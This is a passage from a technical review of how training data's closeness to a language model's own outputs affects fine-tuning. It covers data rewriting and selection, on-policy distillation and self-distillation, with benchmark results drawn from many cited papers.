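Karan and colleagues also varied the distance from the base model while keeping the problems, the expert solutions and the share of correct answers nearly constant. As they increased the number of MCMC steps from zero to ten, KL(rewritten‖base) fell steadily and chemistry accuracy tended to rise, from 61.3% to 66.0%. Qwen trained on solutions resampled for Olmo reached 57.3%, less than with the expert's original text. Both resampled sets were about 94% correct, so correctness can't explain the gap. Most likely, the text suited Olmo and not Qwen, although the two sets may also differ in the quality of their reasoning.

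These experiments changed wording and reasoning together. To separate the two, *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a student model and a teacher model write each solution together. The student wrote connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher wrote the code, calculations and problem-solving steps. Each model produced up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cut the text where the other model should take over. The student also wrote the final answer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, the paper trained Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming questions.

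| Accuracy (%) | LiveCodeBench v5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Teacher's solutions | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Student's retelling of teacher's answers | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| Best of five student solutions | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| Joint solutions | 62.9 | 25.4 |

The teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens in the joint solutions, so replacing little more than a fifth of the text turned a large loss into a gain. This is strong evidence that style matters, but the joint solutions also differed from the teacher's own in correctness. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, they scored 11 points higher on OJBench, partly because the student's influence made the reasoning shorter.

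Retelling lowered accuracy here, although it had helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may take shortcuts when it can see a reference answer. Its text would then lack the search and checking it needs to solve a problem alone. That would matter more for Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, than for the models Zhao and colleagues trained.

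In an earlier study, *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) tried to separate the effects of style and detail by training Mistral-7B on different solutions to 1,000 school mathematics problems. The model scored 43.4% after training on human solutions, 50.6% when GPT-4 had expanded those solutions in the human style, and 57.4% with step-by-step solutions of similar length in GPT-4's own style. Detail and style therefore seem to have contributed about equally, though GPT-4 may also have used different solution methods. Training on GPT-4's direct answers gave the highest score, 59.7%, although they were little more than half as long as the expanded human solutions.

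A solution's closeness to the model's own distribution can matter more than its correctness. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that SFT on model-written solutions with wrong final answers could beat SFT on correct human-written ones. They suggest that many of the model-written solutions contain useful steps before the error. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also improved results, which suggests that wording matters, since the underlying solutions were the same.

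Correctness still mattered when the same model wrote all the solutions. On the number puzzle Countdown, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on a larger Gemma model's correct solutions and 16% after training on its incorrect ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B showed similar gaps.

### Choosing the most probable answer

Selection leaves every solution as it is, so it avoids the errors that rewriting can introduce. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, a method that collects several answers to each question and keeps those with the highest probability under the base model. It then trains on them with ordinary SFT.

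For their main experiment, Zhang, Dai and Peng took about 80,000 questions in programming, mathematics and logic. They gathered answers from six models and filtered them for validity. The table shows averages over nine scores.

| Average score (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| Strongest model's answers | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
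| Random answers, three times as many | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| GRAPE | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

All four learners did better when trained on answers selected by GRAPE than on answers from the strongest model, which had 405 billion parameters. The researchers had filtered the answers, so differences in correctness are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

A second experiment used existing answers from public datasets and also tested selecting the least probable ones. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9% when trained on the most probable answers, 32.8% on random ones and 30.8% on the least probable. (The results table labels the last group "highest", apparently by mistake.) There was no correctness filter this time, so the least probable answers may also have been worse.

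### Balancing familiarity and new information

SFT hardly changes a model that is already certain of every token, so a model's most probable answers, such as its own, are not always the best ones to train on. Zhang, Dai and Peng found that self-generated answers could do harm. They sampled answers from a fine-tuned copy of a base model and trained the original base model on them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.4% with these answers, against 36.8% with the original dataset. They attribute the lower score to reduced variety, and the copy's mistakes may also have contributed.

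Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, looked for the best distance by training five students on long reasoning traces from each of eleven teachers. The table shows six of the teachers for one student, Qwen2.5-7B, ordered by surprisal (the average negative log-probability per token).

| Teacher | Surprisal | Rank-Surprisal Ratio | Accuracy after SFT (%) |
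|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Accuracy was highest at moderate surprisal. The teachers also differ in skill and style, but skill alone doesn't explain the pattern, since DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger than Qwen3-8B.

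The third column is the researchers' own measure. A token's rank is its place in the student's ordering of possible next tokens, with 1 for the most probable. For a whole answer,

$$\mathrm{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_t \min(\mathrm{rank}_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t -\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and a lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5. The ratio is 0.87 for a second-ranked token with a probability of 0.1, and 8.7 for a token ranked 60th with a probability of 0.001. The measure therefore favours tokens that the student would not usually choose but already considers plausible.

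Across the five students, the new measure's average rank correlation with accuracy after training was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal. When Yang and colleagues used it to pick one of 33 traces for each problem, Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.2%. Picking the trace with the lowest surprisal, which is close to GRAPE's rule, gave 46.4%, barely above the 45.7% from random choice. GRAPE may have worked better in its own tests because the candidates there were mostly shorter worked solutions. The new measure has no theoretical derivation and depends on the cap on rank. Lowering the cap from 100 to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70. All the tests used mathematical training data.

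Zhang, Liu and colleagues found a similar optimum for individual tokens. They added the entropy at each position to the token's log-probability, which measures how much less likely the token is than what the model would typically write there. They trained only on tokens above a cut-off. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.7% with a cut-off of −1 nat, 59.1% with −5 and 52.5% with −10. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 52.7%, 55.0% and 52.8% at the same cut-offs, although most of its gain between −1 and −5 came from a single benchmark.

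Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, instead select the answers that should make the training loss fall fastest. Under continuous gradient descent, the loss L falls at the rate ρL, where ρ is the squared length of the gradient divided by L. Computing a gradient for every candidate would be expensive, so they estimate its size from the SFT push on the logits. Up to a shared factor, answer k gets the score

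$$2\sum_t \lVert e_{y_t} - \pi_t \rVert^2 - \bar\rho\,\ell_k$$

where the first term adds up the squared pushes, ℓ_k is the answer's loss and ρ̄ is the average rate across the candidates. A token the model is certain of adds almost nothing to either term. For a very improbable token, the squared push can't exceed 2, but the loss keeps growing, so the score eventually falls. This rule also favours a middle distance, although it starts from the speed of learning. Choosing purely for speed would put all the weight on a single answer, so Yu and colleagues add a penalty for moving too far from an even mixture. They report better results than earlier selection methods across several models and reasoning tasks.

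These selection methods score answers under the model as it was before training. As the model learns, some of the chosen answers become too familiar to teach it much, while answers that were once too far from its distribution may become useful. Zhao and colleagues suggest rewriting the data for each batch as training proceeds, but did not test this.

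## Having a teacher score the learner's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes new answers for every update, so the training text changes as the model does. A second model, the teacher, only scores the student's tokens.

For each prompt, the student samples an answer. The teacher then reads it in one pass and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, given the prompt and the student's own text up to that point. The loss is KL(student‖teacher), estimated from the student's samples:

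$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Thinking Machines implements this as reinforcement learning in which each token has its own advantage, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.18. If the student gives it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the advantage is −5.7. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage, based only on the final reward.

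In one example, a 4-billion-parameter student got a question wrong because it treated it as plain arithmetic and missed that ice cubes melt in a frying pan. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the misguided phrases. It gave no penalty to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the reasoning before it. A single reward for the whole answer can't show which tokens led to the error. The method can also use unfinished answers for training, since it doesn't need a final result.

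### Answers the student rarely gives

Like the policy gradient, on-policy distillation has little effect on answers the student rarely gives. Suppose a teacher gives the three answers in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50.

| | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right, rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
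| Push on the logits, SFT on the teacher's answers | −0.850 | +0.351 | +0.499 |
| Push on the logits, on-policy distillation | −0.401 | +0.392 | +0.009 |

The push on C is about ten times as large as with a right-or-wrong reward, but less than a fiftieth as large as under SFT. On-policy distillation therefore mostly moves probability from A to B, even though the teacher slightly prefers C. Thinking Machines generally applies the method after SFT, which makes more of the teacher's tokens likely enough for the student to sample.

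### From research to large training pipelines

Agarwal and colleagues set out the general method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024). *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of later work, reports that they compared loss functions on the student's own text and that KL(student‖teacher) gave the best scores but the least varied answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were all using on-policy distillation by 2026.

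The Qwen3 Technical Report compares two ways of further training a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours.

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce this saving in October 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a stronger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates, using 77,000 prompts. They estimated by extrapolation that SFT alone would take about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%.

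| Further training, from 60% to 70% | Student's operations | Teacher's operations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation used about a ninth of the compute that SFT did if the SFT answers already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation. The table counts the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter one because it worked slightly better.

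None of these figures includes the computation needed to create the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained the base model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten updates, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. This reduction applies only to copying a skill that has already been found, and Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation on finding it.

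### Restoring a company assistant

Thinking Machines also used on-policy distillation to repair the damage from SFT. They wanted an assistant that knew their internal documents and still followed instructions, and began with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well.

| Score (%) | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
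| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Qwen3-8B was further trained on a mixture of documents and chat data. It had written the chat answers itself, but no proportion of chat data fully preserved its ability to follow instructions. In the distillation stage, the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher and scored the further-trained model's answers to general chat prompts. This restored most of the lost ability. The model's knowledge of the documents also rose by five points, although the prompts were unrelated to them.

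SFT on a model's own answers can cause this kind of damage even without any new material. Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate when Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on its own unfiltered samples. The SFT gradient on these samples is zero when averaged over all possible answers, but any particular batch has a nonzero gradient that moves the model slightly. As the model changes, the fixed answers gradually become off-policy. In on-policy distillation, a student identical to its teacher gets an advantage of exactly zero on every token, so no batch moves it.

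### A teacher made from the student

A stronger teacher may be too expensive or may not exist. Self-distillation uses the same model as both teacher and student, and gives the teacher extra information in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use an expert's demonstration as that extra information, in a method they call Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees the demonstration and an instruction to respond in its own way.

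On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when given the demonstration. With the demonstration, the model serves as the teacher, and it stayed fairly close to the original model: KL(teacher‖original) was 0.68 nats, compared with a KL(trained‖original) of 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT. In earlier experiments, distance from the original model predicted forgetting. Consistent with this, SDFT caused much less forgetting than SFT.

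SDFT can teach facts as well as skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. After SDFT, the model scored 89% on direct questions and 98% on questions that used the facts indirectly. After SFT, it scored 80% on both. Reinforcement learning on an expert's masked opening gives the model no direct signal for recalling a fact it lacks. In SDFT, the teacher has the fact in its context, so it can raise the probability of the right token at any point in the student's answer.

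The choice of loss probably helps here. The theory behind SDFT uses KL(student‖teacher), but KL(teacher‖student), computed at each position of the student's own text, worked best in practice. This loss pushes each token's logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's. A token can therefore get a strong push even if the student never samples it, so the student can learn new content from the teacher while training on its own text.

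Both the informed teacher and the text freshly generated by the student contributed to the result. On the tool-use task, training on fixed answers written by the same teacher beat ordinary SFT but fell short of SDFT. SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time.

Small models benefit less because they make poorer use of a demonstration. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Karan and colleagues likewise found that self-distillation lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics. SDFT was also poor at turning a model that did not reason step by step into one that did. It worked well with short demonstrations when the model already reasoned at length. For example, Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on medical questions before training, 23.5%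 after SFT on answers without reasoning, and 43.7% after SDFT.

### Feedback as the extra information

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replace the expert's demonstration with feedback on the student's own attempt. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the extra information f can be an error message from running the student's code or a correct answer that the student gave in another attempt at the same problem. The advantage of a token is

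$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If an error message reports a division by zero, the tokens that caused it become less likely and get negative advantages, while the rest of the program is largely unaffected. Error messages are useful even when every attempt fails, a case in which GRPO provides no learning signal. On programming questions that a model solved in less than 3% of 64 attempts, SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

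In the main programming experiment, Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO and with an off-policy version that trained Qwen3-8B by SFT on the informed teacher's correct answers. The last column averages four scores for instruction following, open-ended requests, creative writing and general knowledge.

| Score (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 43.5 |
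| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO learned more than the off-policy version and forgot only about a point less, so the comparison is much stronger evidence that fresh samples help a model learn than that they protect its other abilities. The gap isn't explained by SDPO's teacher improving with the student while the off-policy version's teacher stayed fixed. With a teacher frozen at its starting parameters, SDPO still reached a best score of 48.8%. A teacher that matched the student's latest parameters at every update did much worse, at 36.1%, and training eventually diverged.

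SDPO also depends on model size. Its lead over GRPO grew with larger Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Text the teacher would not write

On-policy distillation avoids training the student on text the student would not write, as SFT does, but the teacher then has to score text that the teacher would not write. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They found that teachers gave the students' tokens lower probabilities than the students did. This is weak evidence by itself, because the average gap in log-probability is KL(student‖teacher), which is never negative. They also compared the teacher's predictions after student-written text with its predictions after its own text, and found that the two differed more as the answers got longer.

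A more direct test is to have the teacher finish an answer that the student started. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on competition problems, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a weaker model as the student. The teacher's accuracy was 61.0% when it was given only the problem, 28.9% when it continued from half of a student's answer and 22.4% when it continued from 90% of one. The student's own accuracy was 12.5%, so the teacher's lead shrank from 48 percentage points to 10. Li and colleagues likewise found that a teacher's lead fell from 37 points after 1,000 tokens of a student's answer to 2 points after 16,000.

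Some of this loss comes from mistakes in the openings, which would make the problem harder for any model to finish. Neither study gave the teacher its own openings for comparison. Still, long answers also caused problems in training. Li and colleagues found that maximum lengths of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best, and that training became unstable late in the run with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. At 15,000, the student's entropy rose first at the ends of answers, then spread towards the beginning.

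### Stronger teachers that do not help

A teacher's benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a student can learn from it. Li and colleagues compared two teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was made by applying reinforcement learning to the student itself, and with it the student closed more than 80% of the gap in accuracy. The other, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but the student did not improve with it.

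They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. It lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning when its own earlier version was the teacher. It fell to about the same level with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored higher than JustRL-1.5B. The two teachers, both DeepSeek models, evidently gave much the same guidance on the student's text despite their difference in size.

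Li and colleagues conclude from these and similar experiments that the teacher has to meet two conditions: it must reason in a way compatible with the student's, and it must know something the student hasn't already learned from the same training data. The 7-billion-parameter teacher met the first condition but apparently not the second. Its scores still separated the student's right and wrong answers as well as JustRL-1.5B's did. Li and colleagues suspect that the updates from its scores on different tokens partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

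SFT can help with the first condition. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers from a 4-billion-parameter teacher before starting on-policy distillation. This off-policy cold start gave better results throughout training than on-policy distillation from the base model. The student also received much more training in total, so the closer match with the teacher may not account for all of the gain.

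### Limiting or retraining the teacher

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, focus on individual tokens with extreme scores. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher one in a million, the advantage is −12.6, which can dominate an update. Their method accepts each sampled token with probability

$$P_{\text{accept}} = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)},\, 1\right)$$

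and applies the usual score only to accepted tokens. For a probability ratio ρ below 1, the average contribution is then ρ log ρ, which is never larger than 0.37 in size. At rejected tokens, the student learns from the teacher's 64 most probable alternatives through KL(teacher‖student). The student also starts from teacher-written openings, which shrink to nothing over the course of training.

With DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student, average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 41.3% before training, 46.8% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 49.9% with the full method. Just ignoring the extreme tokens gave 47.7%. Using KL(teacher‖student) everywhere, again limited to 64 tokens, reduced accuracy to 1.4%. Xing and colleagues attribute this drop to the limit, which could also explain why the result differs from SDFT, where the same order of KL worked well.

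Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead adapt the teacher to the student's text. They cut the student's answers at random points and use reinforcement learning to train the teacher to finish them correctly, without training it to write the openings. The adapted teacher then scores the student's answers in the usual way. In the table, the teacher comes first in each column heading, and the scores are the student's averages on five mathematics competitions.

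| Student's accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B, DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Original teacher | 31.5 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| Teacher with more training on whole problems | 32.0 | 32.4 | – |
| Teacher trained on student openings | 35.3 | 33.2 | 42.8 |

The DeepSeek 7B teacher barely helped until it had further training, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result for the same pair. Training the Qwen3-4B teacher on the student's openings raised its accuracy from 22.4% to 47.7% when it continued from 90% of the way through a student's answer. That removed about a third of the earlier failures, so unrecoverable openings can't explain all of them. The teacher's accuracy on whole problems fell from 61.0% to 54.4%, but its student still improved. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the 0.8-point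 gain with JustRL-1.5B could be noise.

In a third approach, Wang, Yan and colleagues monitor how probable each of the student's reasoning steps is under the teacher. When a step's probability falls below a limit, which is looser where the teacher is uncertain, the method goes back to the last acceptable point and has the teacher continue from there. The student then trains on text that includes both its mistake and the correction. The researchers report an average gain of about 3%.

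### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A teacher that has seen the answer may reward tokens for reasons the student can't use. *PAST* (2026) shows this with a constructed task in which the answer is a string of zeros and ones, correct only if every digit is the same. The student picks each digit at random, so with 20 digits it succeeds about twice in a million attempts. The teacher sees the student's complete answer and predicts its last digit at every position. The teacher would always succeed if it wrote its own answer this way. But the student can't know the last digit in advance, and that digit is equally likely to be zero or one, so on average the teacher recommends each equally often. The student already picks them equally often, so distillation teaches it nothing.

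In practice, the student may instead memorise which solution belongs to which question. *DemoPSD* (2026) cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues in which useful guidance dominates early in training and this leakage dominates later, as the student approaches the teacher's average behaviour. Some leaks are easy to see, as in the SDFT experiments, where students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed such phrases.

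A more serious concern is that self-distillation can make the student reason less carefully. Robert and Qader describe work by Shen and colleagues showing that the advantage in self-distillation measures how much the teacher's extra information raises a token's probability. A teacher given the answer assigns less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so training discourages them, although the student needs the checks and changes of direction that they introduce. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, self-distillation lowered the accuracy of models that already reasoned at length by up to 17% in relative terms, while instruction-tuned models benefited.

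Shorter reasoning isn't always worse. SDPO's answers on science and tool-use tasks were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and its overall accuracy was higher (70.2% against 66.6%). Self-distillation may, however, reduce the variety of answers. Robert and Qader cite a result from Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which it raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%. SDFT, by contrast, improved pass@k for k up to 128. The results probably differ because SDFT's demonstrations came from experts, whereas Nicolicioiu and colleagues drew theirs from the student's own successful answers, which mostly repeat the methods it already uses most.

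Models that handle images may learn to answer without using the image. In *CV-OPD*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took a student whose teacher had seen a close-up of the relevant part of each picture, and tested it on pictures with that part hidden. When black masks hid it, the student answered 43.5% of questions correctly, against 42.4% for the model before distillation. When random noise hid it, the scores were 48.7% and 42.9%. The benchmark has 191 questions, so the student's leads were about two questions and eleven, and only the second is much evidence of a shortcut. The researchers also trained the student to differ from a second teacher that saw an irrelevant part of the picture, which raised average accuracy on ordinary pictures from 75.9% to 78.2%.

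How much harm a leak does seems to depend on what the teacher sees. Robert and Qader suggest that information is safer if the student could work it out from what it has at test time, so a bare final answer is the riskiest choice and a plan or an error message is less risky. They acknowledge that the evidence for this ranking is incomplete. In one comparison they cite, by Kara and Ersoy, the student scored 5.3 points higher when the teacher saw a critique instead of a reference solution. The critique kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. In another, by Yu and colleagues, a student scored 59.5% when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0% when it saw nothing extra and 71.3% when it saw hints for each step. The teacher in that comparison was a stronger model, so the result may not carry over to self-distillation.
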